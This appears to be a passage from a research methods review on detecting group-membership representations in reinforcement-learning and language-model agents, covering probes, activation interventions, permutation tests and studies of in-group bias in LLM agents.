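| Colour | 0 if they share a colour, 1 otherwise |
| Expected reward | Difference between the average rewards from meeting i and meeting j |
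| Similarity to the agent | Difference between how often i and j make the same choice as the agent |
| Latent groups | 1 − P(i and j are in the same group, given everyone's behaviour) |
| Mutual concern | (1 − λᵢⱼ) / 2, with the welfare trade-off ratio λ scaled from −1 to 1 |
| Conflict roles | 1 − the share of conflicts involving both in which they fill the roles of allies |

A network that stores a separate record of each individual might keep them all equally far apart. Equal distances cannot correlate with anything because they do not vary between pairs, so the test with new individuals is a better way to detect such a network.

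Some hypotheses make very different predictions for the same behaviour. *Social structure learning in human anterior insula* compared a hypothesis based on similarity to oneself with one based on latent groups. Suppose the agent and two others each make eight choices between two options. Individual 2 agrees with the agent only on the first four choices, and individual 3 only on the last four. Both agree with the agent half the time, so the similarity hypothesis predicts a distance of 0 between individuals 2 and 3. But they never agree with each other, so the latent-group hypothesis predicts a distance close to 1.

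Leibo and colleagues suggested including a prediction based on the conflict roles that Pietraszewski defined. If individuals 1 and 2 took part in ten of his three-party attack sequences and acted as allies in nine, their predicted distance is 0.1.

When the sides are fixed and everyone is loyal, this matrix will be almost identical to the group prediction in the worked example, so the analysis cannot favour either. The two predictions would differ if the groups united against a common invader. The conflict-role hypothesis predicts that the distances between members of the two groups will shrink while the invader is present, whereas the distances should not change if the agents represent fixed group labels. The agents would need to have met such invaders in training.

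The experimenter can test more directly whether the network represents roles by comparing whole incidents instead of individuals. In each incident, the agent watches one figure attack another while a bystander looks on. The table uses the same four individuals as before.

| Incident | Attacker | Victim | Bystander | Bystander belongs with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 (red) | 3 (red) | 2 (blue) | Attacker |
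| II | 4 (blue) | 2 (blue) | 3 (red) | Attacker |
| III | 1 (red) | 3 (red) | 4 (blue) | Victim |

Under the conflict-role hypothesis, the network's states should be similar in incidents I and II, because the bystander is the attacker's ally in both. If the network encodes colours or individuals, its states should be more alike in I and III, which have the same attacker and victim and matching colours throughout. For agents trained in cooperation, the incidents would again have to show a figure choosing whom to approach instead of an attack.

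Where several predictions overlap, the experimenter can fit them together in one regression, which estimates how much each contributes when the others are held constant:

d = β₀ + β₁ × group + β₂ × colour + β₃ × reward

Choosing the individuals carefully makes the estimates more reliable. In the four-individual example, the group and colour predictions have a correlation of −0.5. With eight individuals, two of each colour in each group, the correlation weakens to about −0.17.

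The permutation test should then swap only individuals of the same colour between groups, so that the shuffled groups have the same mix of colours as the real ones. With eight individuals, this leaves only 18 possible groupings, so the lowest possible p-value rises to 1/18, or about 0.056. With twelve individuals, three of each colour in each group, there are 200 possible groupings and the p-value can be as low as 0.005.

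## Testing whether agents use the information, and comparing the two kinds of training

A probe can identify an agent's allies perfectly even if the agent takes no account of them when it acts. This is possible because most changes to a network's memory have no immediate effect on action. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained agents that move up, down, left or right on a grid. A memory of 256 units determines the score of each move k,

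sₖ = aₖ · h + bₖ

where h is the list of 256 values, aₖ is a list of weights and bₖ is a constant. Adding a list of numbers w to the memory changes the score by aₖ · w, which is zero if w is perpendicular to aₖ. With only four moves, at least 252 of the 256 independent directions in which the memory can change leave the next move exactly as it was. A linear probe could read group membership from any of them.

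Information in those directions may still affect behaviour later, because each step's memory feeds into the next, or it may be a by-product of processing the picture that never affects anything. To find out, the experimenter has to make an intervention, a deliberate change to the network's internal state, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

### Reversing who counts as an ally

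The choice test proposed earlier, between a new green figure and a new yellow one, suits this purpose. The greens side with the agent's old partners in some episodes and the yellows in others. Just before the two candidates appear, the experimenter saves the memory state h. A probe learns to distinguish episodes with green allies from episodes with yellow allies, which gives a list of weights w and a constant b. In fresh episodes, the experimenter then reflects the state across the probe's boundary:

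h′ = h − 2(w · h + b)w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This reverses the sign of the probe's sum and leaves everything perpendicular to w alone. In the three-unit example used earlier to explain probes, w was (1, 2, 0.5), b was −1 and h was (0.2, 0.9, −0.4). The reflection moves h to about (−0.10, 0.29, −0.55), and the probe's probability falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

If the agent relies on this variable, it should now choose the yellow figure even though it has just watched green figures side with its partners. A reversal is much better evidence than a mere change, because a push that only disrupted the memory would leave the agent choosing at random. In an invented example, an agent chooses green in 85 per cent of episodes with green allies and 15 per cent of episodes with yellow allies, so changing what it saw lowers the rate by 70 points. If the push lowers the rate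 from 85 to 20 per cent, a drop of 65 points, it has 93 per cent of that effect.

The agent should otherwise behave as before, reaching food and avoiding walls as well as it did without the push. Pushes of the same length in other directions help rule out simpler explanations.

| Direction of the push | Choice of partner | Foraging and movement |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership | Reverses | Unchanged |
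| Random | Hardly changes | Hardly change |
| Colour the agent saw last | Does not reverse | Unchanged |
| Expected reward | May reverse | Foraging probably changes too |

The first row shows the expected result for a group variable. The colour direction must be estimated from episodes in which colour and group membership are unrelated. If the colour direction still overlaps with the group direction, the experimenter can subtract the overlap and push the agent's activations along what remains.

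An agent that reverses its choice between two candidates hasn't necessarily changed how it treats a whole group. The experimenter should therefore derive the direction from episodes with some members of each team, then present the remaining members one at a time and check that a single push along that direction changes how the agent treats all of them.

If the push changes nothing, the agent may not be using the information. But the network may also have a second copy in another layer, or it may work out membership again from the next few pictures. Or the probe may have found a direction that is only correlated with the one the network uses. Before concluding that the agent doesn't use membership, the experimenter should push several layers at once, repeat the push at every step, and try removing the information entirely.

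### Steering an agent through a puzzle

Bush and colleagues probed their Sokoban agent and then intervened on it in this way, and their work is the best model for a study of groups. For each square of the board, one kind of probe predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. The possible answers for each were up, down, left, right and never.

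The network's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 values for each square in each layer. To change the plan for one square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for the desired answer to the values for that square:

g′ = g + wₖ

They built levels with a short route, which the agent would normally take, and a long one. At every step they added the weights for "never" along the short route. Until the agent had taken the long route, they also added the weights for the direction that led into it. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

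| Route that the intervention changed | Layer | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better than the random ones in every case, and after an intervention the probes also decoded a different plan from the network. But the random probes succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance along the short route leaves the long one as the obvious alternative. Their results also varied widely. For the agent's own route in the third layer, their average was 27.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 37.9, so some must have worked well and others hardly at all. Five random probes are too few to describe such a spread. A study of groups should use a hundred or more, which adds little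 work once the agent exists.

Bush and colleagues also steered the agent towards the best solution in levels that it could not solve by itself. This is useful evidence because damage to a network seldom improves its performance. In a study of groups, the experimenter could select episodes in which the agent mistakes an ally for an outsider and test whether steering corrects the mistake.

The method will be harder to apply to groups. Bush and colleagues knew which part of the memory to change because the network's design ties each part to a square. A general-purpose memory has no part assigned in advance to green figures or alliances. Their main results also come from a single trained agent, which is enough to show that such a network can learn to plan, but not that one kind of training produces more planning than another. They found signs of planning in a network of another design and in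 a second game, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### What recordings from mice and agents add

Two studies from Weizhe Hong's laboratory at UCLA combine recordings from interacting mice with analyses of trained agents. In both, the researchers compared training in which the partner mattered with training in which it did not, and intervened on the agents' networks.

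In the agent experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a chaser and an explorer move on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, and each sees an area of 7 by 7 cells. The explorer earns reward for visiting new cells, and the chaser for colliding with the explorer. The chaser also earns a little for exploring. In the non-social version, neither agent sees the other, and a collision earns no more reward than a step in which nothing happens. Zhang and colleagues trained ten pairs in each version, starting each pair from different random weights.

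Chasers in the social version learned to follow the explorer and keep it in view. Chasers in the non-social version collided with the explorer no more often than untrained agents. Classifiers could detect collisions from the social agents' memories and tell whether the partner was approaching or escaping, but they could not identify the partner's behaviour from the non-social agents' memories.

The researchers also looked for activity that the two networks had in common. They searched for a weighted sum of one agent's units and a weighted sum of the other's that rise and fall together, choosing the weights u and v to maximise

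covariance(u · h₁, v · h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the states of the two memories. They then looked for further pairs of sums, each perpendicular to the earlier ones, and kept those that exceeded what they found after shifting one recording in time. Social pairs had several of these "shared dimensions". Non-social pairs had almost none, even when the researchers let them see each other.

To test whether this activity mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's memory before it chose each move:

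h′ = (I − PPᵀ)h

The columns of P are the ten directions, and multiplying by I − PPᵀ removes any component along them. After this removal, the chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less and stayed farther away. Removing about the same amount of variation along random directions caused no significant decline. The chaser therefore used the activity it shared with its partner.

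That result about one partner is well controlled. But an agent that chases needs to know where its target is, so any intervention that removes this knowledge will make it worse at chasing. All three measures concern the partner, so they don't show whether the chaser could still explore normally. A study of groups would need to check this.

Zhang and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of freely interacting mice. Dimensions shared between the two animals in a pair accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in the activity of inhibitory neurons, but only about 5 per cent in excitatory neurons. In the inhibitory neurons, this share was larger in pairs that fought more. The researchers suggest that animals pay closer attention to each other during a fight. If so, conflict might also make trained agents track others more closely simply because they watch them more. This is another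 reason to equalise how long agents have one another in view.

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, studied cooperation instead. Two mice on either side of a transparent divider received water only if they poked their noses into their ports within a short time of each other, eventually 0.75 seconds. About three quarters of the pairs learned to coordinate better than chance. In the version for agents, both had to reach their ports within two time steps of each other. The agents first learned to earn rewards individually and then, in a second phase of the same length, together.

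After the cooperative phase, information about the partner explained more of the variation in an agent's memory than it had before, and information about the agent itself explained less. The agents also learned to wait when the partner was still far from its port. Hiding the partner's position reduced successes in the cooperative phase but made no difference in the individual one. However, the agents had trained for twice as long by the end of the cooperative phase, so the extra training could explain part of the change in their memories. A third set of agents that continued to earn rewards individually would have shown how much of the change came from extra training.

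Jiang and colleagues identified units associated with the decisions to hold back and to proceed, and found that disrupting them impaired cooperation. UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* describes the drop in cooperation as dramatic. *Learning to work with others*, a UCLA dissertation that used the same task, reports that silencing units associated with waiting affected behaviour differently from silencing units associated with starting to move. This difference is more informative than the drop in cooperation, because general damage would probably change behaviour in much the same way whichever units were silenced.

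The mouse experiments include a control that would also suit agents. Silencing neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex for one second before a poke made the mice less successful, while silencing them for one second afterwards did not affect the next trials. Changing a group variable just after an agent has committed to a partner should likewise not affect that choice.

Neither study concerns groups. Every experiment involved two individuals, so no agent had to work out who belonged with whom, and none could treat several others as interchangeable. Still, the results fit the view that networks learn to represent social information when it improves their reward. Knowing the partner's position helped both chasers and cooperators, and both kinds of training produced networks that represented the partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues found something similar in their soup-making agents. It remains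 to be tested whether the same is true of group membership.

### The nearest existing comparison

No published study appears to have compared group representations in agents trained in cooperation and agents trained in conflict. The closest is an additional experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which both agents gained a point from interacting. It used the same grid, field of view, amount of training and number of pairs (ten) as the chase. Shared dimensions also appeared in this cooperative game.

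They also appeared in two other games. In one, a red and a blue agent can collect coins of either colour, but taking a coin of the other's colour makes the other agent lose two points. In the other, a Melting Pot game, one player gathers food and another hunts the gatherer. The agents in these games had different kinds of memory and different surroundings from those in the chase, so any differences in the results would be weak evidence about conflict.

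The version of the chase in which both agents gain is much better matched to the original, but comparing the two would still have problems. Agents that gain from meeting stay together, whereas an explorer flees from its chaser, so the amount of contact differs. The main article reports only that shared dimensions were present in all the additional games, not whether cooperation or competition produced more of them. Each agent also has only one partner, so even a clear difference would not be evidence about groups.

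### Making the populations comparable

A direct test would use several populations in each of the four worlds described earlier and treat each population as one unit of analysis. Likewise, two agents that learn together should count as one unit. Jiang and colleagues base some of their tests on ten such pairs but others on the 20 individual agents. If half the variation lies between pairs, those 20 agents provide only as much information as about 13 independent ones (20 / 1.5).

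It helps to start one population in each world from the same random weights, then repeat this with new weights. The untrained network is then identical across the four worlds, and so is the baseline for the probe. During the test, the experimenter can hold the agent still while it watches others interact, so that every network receives exactly the same pictures. The group score for a population is then

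G = probe accuracy after training − probe accuracy before training

measured in percentage points on new individuals in new colours. Each network needs its own probe, but all the probes should use the same number of examples and the same penalty on large weights.

Agents in the four worlds should also have learned their tasks equally well. Raw rewards are not comparable between games, but the experimenter can express them as a share of what an agent could have learned:

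competence = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the agent's reward, R₀ is the reward of an untrained agent and R* is that of trained agents that can see everyone's group. If these are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.95, competence is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80 per cent. The experimenter can then compare populations when each first reaches 80 per cent, as well as after equal training.

This requires saved copies of the networks from throughout training. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs every 20 iterations up to the hundredth and every 2,000 towards the end, which makes sense because behaviour changes fastest at the beginning. Measuring only at the end could easily miss a temporary difference. If conflict produced a group representation after 100 million steps and cooperation after 300 million, both kinds of agent might look the same after a billion. The bias that Köster and colleagues measured, for example, rose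 and then faded.

Copies of an agent saved during training can also show whether a representation and a behaviour emerge together. Bush and colleagues saved their agent every million steps for the first 50 million. Copies with more readable plans gained more from extra time to compute before the first move. This supports their interpretation, but many things improve during training, so they would correlate even if they were unrelated. The intervention is better evidence that the plans affected the agent's behaviour. In a study of groups, it would be worth repeating the intervention on each saved copy to find out when the group variable begins to affect the agent's choices.

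### Which pattern would mean what

In all four worlds, the figures need to belong to two groups, with members of each group spending time together. Otherwise the worlds where membership doesn't affect the agent's payoff would contain no groups to detect. The table shows four possible outcomes, using invented numbers. Each number is an average group score over ten populations, with the amount of contact held equal.

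| Interpretation | 1. All friendly | 2. Two conventions | 3. Friends and robbers | 4. All robbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only group-dependent payoffs matter | 1 | 24 | 25 | 2 |
| Conflict strengthens the effect of group-dependent payoffs | 1 | 14 | 30 | 2 |
| Conflict matters even when groups do not affect payoffs | 1 | 3 | 25 | 23 |
| No group representation forms, and familiarity may explain any bias | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

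The first and third worlds alone could not distinguish the first three rows. The second world distinguishes the first row from the other two, and the fourth distinguishes the second row from the third.

Three calculations summarise the results, with G₁ to G₄ standing for the scores in the four worlds:

effect of payoffs = (G₂ + G₃)/2 − (G₁ + G₄)/2

effect of conflict = (G₃ + G₄)/2 − (G₁ + G₂)/2

interaction = (G₃ − G₄) − (G₂ − G₁)

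The interaction measures how much more group-dependent payoffs matter when there is conflict. In the second row, the effect of payoffs is 28 points with conflict and 13 without, which gives an average of 20.5 and an interaction of 15. The effect of conflict is 8.5 points.

How many populations this takes depends on how much they vary. If scores within a world have a standard deviation s and there are m populations per world, the standard error is s/√m for each of the two effects and 2s/√m for the interaction. With s = 8 and m = 10, the interaction of 15 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 25. With five populations per world, the interval would run from roughly 0 to 30, and the experimenter could not rule out that conflict adds nothing. A small pilot study can estimate s before the expensive training begins. (These intervals treat all 40 populations as independent. If those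 with the same starting weights turn out alike, comparing them within each set will give narrower intervals.)

The same caution applies to a negative result. In the first row, the effect of conflict is 1 point, with an interval of about −4 to 6, which would rule out a large effect but not a small one.

Low scores in every world do not show where a bias comes from, so familiarity needs a separate test. The first and fourth worlds are the most useful for this, since partners from both groups are equally good in one and equally bad in the other. The experimenter can give each group a fixed colour and schedule four meetings in five with reds. In the toy calculation for the coordination game, the agent preferred red because its estimate for red rose faster. If the agent instead loses a point at every meeting, that estimate falls faster, and the agent should prefer blue. If familiarity causes the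 bias, then, the agent should prefer red where partners are good and blue where they are bad, and should have no preference in either world once it meets both groups equally often. If the agents behaved this way and the scores matched the last row of the table, there would be no reason to suppose that they represented groups.

The experimenter should record the results of the interventions in a second table of the same kind. For each population, the entry is how often pushing the group variable reverses the agent's choice, minus how often random pushes do. The two tables may differ. Suppose that group scores are 24 and 25 in the second and third worlds, but the push reverses 10 per cent of choices in the second and 60 per cent in the third. Membership would then be about equally readable after both kinds of training, but only the agents trained with robbers would clearly be using the variable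 that the probe found. The comparison is fair only if the test uses a choice that both populations learned to make, such as which of two figures to approach. Otherwise, an agent that used group membership only to decide which resource to carry could appear not to use membership at all.

### Moving agents from one world to the other

Populations may differ because of what they are doing now or what they learned earlier. To separate the two, the experimenter can make two copies of each population trained in the second and third worlds. One copy stays and the other moves to the other world, and both train for the same number of further steps. The copies that stay show how much the agents would have changed without the move. The two-phase training by Jiang and colleagues lacked this control.

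In the second row of the invented table, the scores are 14 for two conventions and 30 for friends and robbers. If populations that move from friends and robbers to two conventions fall to 14, the stronger representation depends on continuing conflict. If they remain near 30 while populations that always had conventions stay at 14, the effect of conflict persists after the conflict ends. The experimenter also needs to move populations from conventions to robbers, since agents might acquire a representation quickly under conflict and lose it slowly once the conflict ends.

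The experimenter can also measure how fast the agents adapt. Suppose that new agents need 200 million steps to become competent among friends and robbers, agents from the all-friendly world need 150 million, and agents from the world of two conventions need 80 million. (These figures are invented too.) The first 50 million steps saved would probably reflect general skills, such as moving around and recognising figures. The further 70 million saved by agents from the world of two conventions would suggest that they had learned something about groups in cooperation that they could use in conflict. To check this, the experimenter could remove the group variable from these agents just before they move. If they then need about 150 million steps, and removing random directions instead makes no such difference, the group variable gave them the extra advantage.

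The network's design may affect how cleanly a group variable can be removed. *Learning to work with others* describes agents with two attention heads, parts of a network that each select some of the visual input for further processing. During training, one head came to specialise in the partner and the other in the surroundings, and these agents coped better with new social situations than agents with one head. Keeping information about others separate in this way would make it easier to remove a group variable without disturbing how the agent finds food. It might also make such a variable more likely to form, so the agents in all four worlds would need the same design.

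## How far language-model agents can answer the question

The comparison so far starts from networks with random weights, so any group representation they form must come from the game or the network's design. A language model has already learned to predict the next word in an enormous body of human writing, including war histories, sports reports and textbook accounts of Tajfel's experiments. To use it as an agent, an experimenter describes a situation in a prompt and treats the model's answer as its action. If the agent favours its own group, it may have learned the bias from that writing rather than from the game.

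Some of the bias is clearly inherited from training data. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) gave 77 language models sentence openings such as "We are" to complete. They found biases similar to those of people, even though the models had no teammates or opponents and nothing to gain.

Most experiments with language-model agents also involve no training. The weights stay fixed, and only the prompt changes from round to round, as a record of what has happened is added to it. Like the choice test, these experiments can show how a model uses evidence about groups, but not how training in cooperation or conflict would change that.

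### What a bare label does

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* put 64 agents running on OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini into two arbitrary groups. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 treated both recipients equally, and lower columns favoured the first. When both recipients belonged to the same group, the average choice was between 6.5 and 6.9. When the first was from the agent's own group and the second from the other, the average fell to 4.67, 4.17 or 2.84, depending on the payoffs. It was lowest when favouring the agent's own group reduced the other group's points least.

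The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, with an average choice of 6.7 to 7.0. The researchers suggest that the models have learned a norm about treating humans fairly, which overrides a bias absorbed from human text. This is a guess, because they measured no internal states, but nothing in the game itself could have taught the agents to treat humans differently. The experiment did not vary competition, and the allocator's choices never affected its own points.

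Similarity between agents is different from a shared label. *Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), a study of how agents choose collaborators, gave agents a personality and offered them equally capable partners. Over 225 trials, they chose partners with a similar personality less often than chance. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) defined the ingroup by similarity of persona and had agents choose between information from a similar peer and from a dissimilar one. Given the first study's result, an experimenter should not assume that agents will treat similar others as their group.

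### Stakes and observed behaviour

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, separated the effect of a label from the effect of experience. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups played ten rounds, in each of which every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, with or without the record of those rounds and with or without visible labels. If F is the points given to the ingroup candidate minus those given to the outgroup candidate, then

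label effect = F(label, no history) − F(no label, no history)

history effect = F(label, history) − F(label, no history)

In one version of the task, the agent lost nothing by giving, while in the other it could keep points for itself. This difference affected gpt-4.1-mini's results.

| Task | Label effect | History effect |
|---|---|---|
| Giving is free | 6.23 | 0.42 |
| Agent can keep points | 1.84 | 3.77 |

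Chen tested fifteen OpenAI models and found the same shift in most of them. Among the twelve with a large label effect in the free version, the median label effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when points were at stake. With points at stake, the history effect was positive for 13 of the 15 models and was about 3.5 to 8 points for 11. The history effect also extended to strangers who carried a familiar label.

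Part of the shift arises because F is limited by how many points an agent gives away. An agent that keeps six of its ten points can't show a favouritism above four, however biased it is. In a smaller run with the option to keep points, agents kept about four and the label effect was about 2.6, or 43 per cent of what they gave away. In the free version, the effect was 6.23 points, or 62 per cent. Measured as a share of points given, the label lost about a third of its effect rather than most of it. Agents with a history also kept fewer points, so the history effect could be larger.

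Chen avoids most of this problem by replacing the ten rounds with invented records, which can reverse the direction of the bias. Chen also hid the labels in the final decision. The table gives F for five of the models, including one of the three Claude models Chen added.

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split equally | Own group favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
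|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| gpt-6-astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group after a history in which their own group had done so. In the last column, which shows a version of a test proposed earlier, eleven of the fifteen relied on the individual's record and the four smallest relied on the group.

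Behaviour in live play can mislead. GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, so its agents saw almost only equal splits. From live play alone, an experimenter would have concluded that the model was insensitive to groups.

A less social explanation for the conformity is that language models are first trained to continue text, and a record full of lines in which Blue gives to Blue makes another such line more likely. The history effect also depended on wording in gpt-4.1-mini, falling from 3.77 to −0.10 when Chen rewrote the prompt as plain prose. The nine stronger models kept an effect above 2 points under all four wordings.

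Chen's agents nevertheless did well on some of the behavioural tests for a group representation. After moving to another group, agents built on 14 models favoured strangers with the new group's label over strangers with the old one, as expected if agents represent membership relative to themselves. But every stranger had a label, so the agents could pass these tests by reading it in the prompt. None of the tests required an agent to work out an unlabelled newcomer's group by watching its behaviour.

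Conflict had a less consistent effect than stakes. In one set of scripts, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. Favouritism rose by 2.4 points for gpt-4o, fell by 2.0 for gpt-5.1 and showed no general change across models. Several models already gave their own group every point they gave away, so their favouritism had little room to rise. Mistreatment by two members of the agent's own group had a clearer effect. Agents of 12 models gave less even to members who had taken no part. Chen recorded allocations and questionnaire answers but not the models' internal activity.

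### Scarcity and threat

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) tested scarcity directly. Twenty agents interacted for 500 turns, choosing actions such as complimenting, cooperating with or criticising a partner. The program picked partners at random, so contact within and between groups did not depend on the agents' preferences. It also kept a trust score between 0 and 1 for each agent towards every other agent, which it updated by fixed rules. Lee ran each condition 20 times with each of six open models.

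When labels were hidden, agents trusted the two groups about equally. When labels were visible, they trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 depending on the model. Scarcity, which limited each agent to two of the most valuable cooperative actions in every ten turns, lowered the average bias in all six models. This is a weak test of Sherif's theory because the groups did not compete for a prize. The limit also left agents less able to favour anyone.

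Lee also logged the agents' written reasons, which included a group name in 6.9 to 30.5 per cent of turns when labels were visible and in about 1 per cent or fewer when they were hidden. Lee takes this as evidence that the models explicitly encode group categories. However, agents would be expected to mention group names less often when the prompt hardly contained them, and a written reason need not reflect the computation that produced the action. Reading the network's activations would give much better evidence.

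Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, did look at activations. They placed 25 agents in a virtual town, divided them into two arbitrary groups and repeatedly inserted statements into their prompts. Some statements described the other group as a threat to the agent's safety and resources, others as a threat to its values and traditions. To find an internal direction for each kind of threat, the researchers averaged the model's activations h over many short stories and took the difference:

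v = mean(h | threat) − mean(h | no threat)

The two directions were distinct, and the statements used in the town activated the intended ones. The researchers built a hostility direction in a similar way and added it to the model's activations while it responded to new encounters. The hostility of its responses rose from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Adding the threat directions derived from the statements had much smaller effects. The researchers had derived the hostility direction by instructing the model to respond with hostility, so the direction may represent hostile writing in general, which makes the increase less surprising.

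In the town, threats to safety and resources increased hostile acts about twice as strongly as threats to values (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). Hostile acts were also less frequent in the hour after friendly contact with the other group. But the agents had read that they were threatened rather than learning it from being attacked. The internal directions represented threat and hostility, and none represented group membership. The same subtraction could be used to look for membership, by comparing scenes in which a figure has sided with the agent to otherwise matched scenes in which it has sided against the agent.

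### When the bias is an input

Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated simpler agents that learn opinions from one another and adjust how much they trust each other. The bias is part of the program. When a biased agent hears an opinion, it replaces its actual level of agreement, h, with

h′ = h + bκ₁κ₂

where κ₁ and κ₂ are +1 or −1 according to each agent's group. With a positive b, opinions from the ingroup seem more agreeable than they are. The simulation therefore can't show whether a bias would form, only what follows from one.

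Even without any built-in bias, the agents split into two camps that trusted their own members, and these camps were unrelated to the assigned labels. An experimenter who probed such a population only for the labels could miss the groups that mattered. It would be safer to identify the camps from the agents' behavior first, then probe for them as well as the labels.

### Whether the model recognises the experiment

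A language model trained on accounts of Tajfel's experiments may simply reproduce their results. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested this objection on several classic experiments. The prompts varied in whether they named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and in whether they used the textbook materials or invented ones with the same structure.

The clearest results come from Bose's tests with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear several others give an obviously wrong answer before giving their own. The open model gpt-oss-120B never conformed unless the prompt named the experiment, in which case it conformed in 83.3 per cent of trials with the textbook materials and 39.2 per cent with invented ones. It sometimes stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer anyway. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or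 not the prompt named the experiment, unless Bose also described them as agreeable. The name might have worked as an instruction, so this does not prove that a model would recognise an unnamed experiment and act out the expected result.

Bose also ran the minimal-group task, but mainly found that the model often refused to take part. It refused more often in some conditions than in others, so the remaining answers are a selected sample. Any study of group bias in language models should report refusals separately for each condition.

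Chen's reversed histories answer the objection better. A model reciting the textbook result would favour its own group, but these models favoured the other group after seeing their own group favour it. The effect of a bare label is more open to the objection. Deleting the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to a quarter, which suggests that the wording had encouraged the agent to play a role. Bose has proposed, but not run, a further check in which the prompt gives the experiment a false name. If agents behave differently when a minimal-group task is called a study of fairness, they are responding to the name.

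### Training a language model further

No published study appears to have measured a language model's group bias, or its internal coding of groups, before and after reinforcement learning in cooperative or competitive games. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of training. According to Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias*, Hu and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback were less hostile towards outgroups, and that further training on partisan text made models about five times more hostile towards a general outgroup. Training can evidently change inherited bias a good deal, but neither result shows what effect playing games would have on it.

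A before-and-after study could train copies of one open model in text versions of the four worlds described earlier. Another copy should train for equally long on a task without other agents, because any further training may alter the model. The prompts must not state who belongs to which group, because a probe would then probably score close to 100 per cent before training began, with almost no room to improve afterwards.

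An advantage of this design over starting from random weights is that copies of one model begin with the same units, so a probe trained before the game may still work afterwards. The experimenter can then ask whether the game created a group variable or used one the model already had. The figures below are invented.

| Outcome | Accuracy of the old probe | Accuracy of a new probe | Choices reversed by pushing along the old direction |
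|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Agent starts using the old variable | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Old variable becomes clearer and the agent uses it | 88% | 88% | 60% |
| A new variable forms beside the old one | 70% | 88% | 10% |

If the old probe fails completely, training may have replaced the variable or merely rearranged the network. Testing old probes for unrelated properties, such as whether a message is a question, would help distinguish these cases. If those probes fail too, training has probably rearranged the whole network.

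Only a language model can show how conflict changes an existing idea of groups. Tajfel's participants also began with such an idea, unlike an agent that starts from random weights. The experimenter could also check whether the effects of a game spread to the model's ordinary writing, for instance by repeating the sentence completions of Hu and colleagues.

Experiments with language-model agents cannot show that reward alone is enough to produce a group representation. However large the change during training, it may build on something the model had already learned from text. Even the new variable in the last row of the table could be a recombination of older ones. Testing whether reward alone is enough requires agents that have never been trained on text.

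Testing both kinds of agent also makes negative results easier to interpret. An agent that started from random weights may fail to track groups because the task was too hard to learn. That explanation is less likely for a language model that could already infer group membership from behavior, so if it still doesn't use membership after training, the experimenter should check whether knowing membership was useful in that game.
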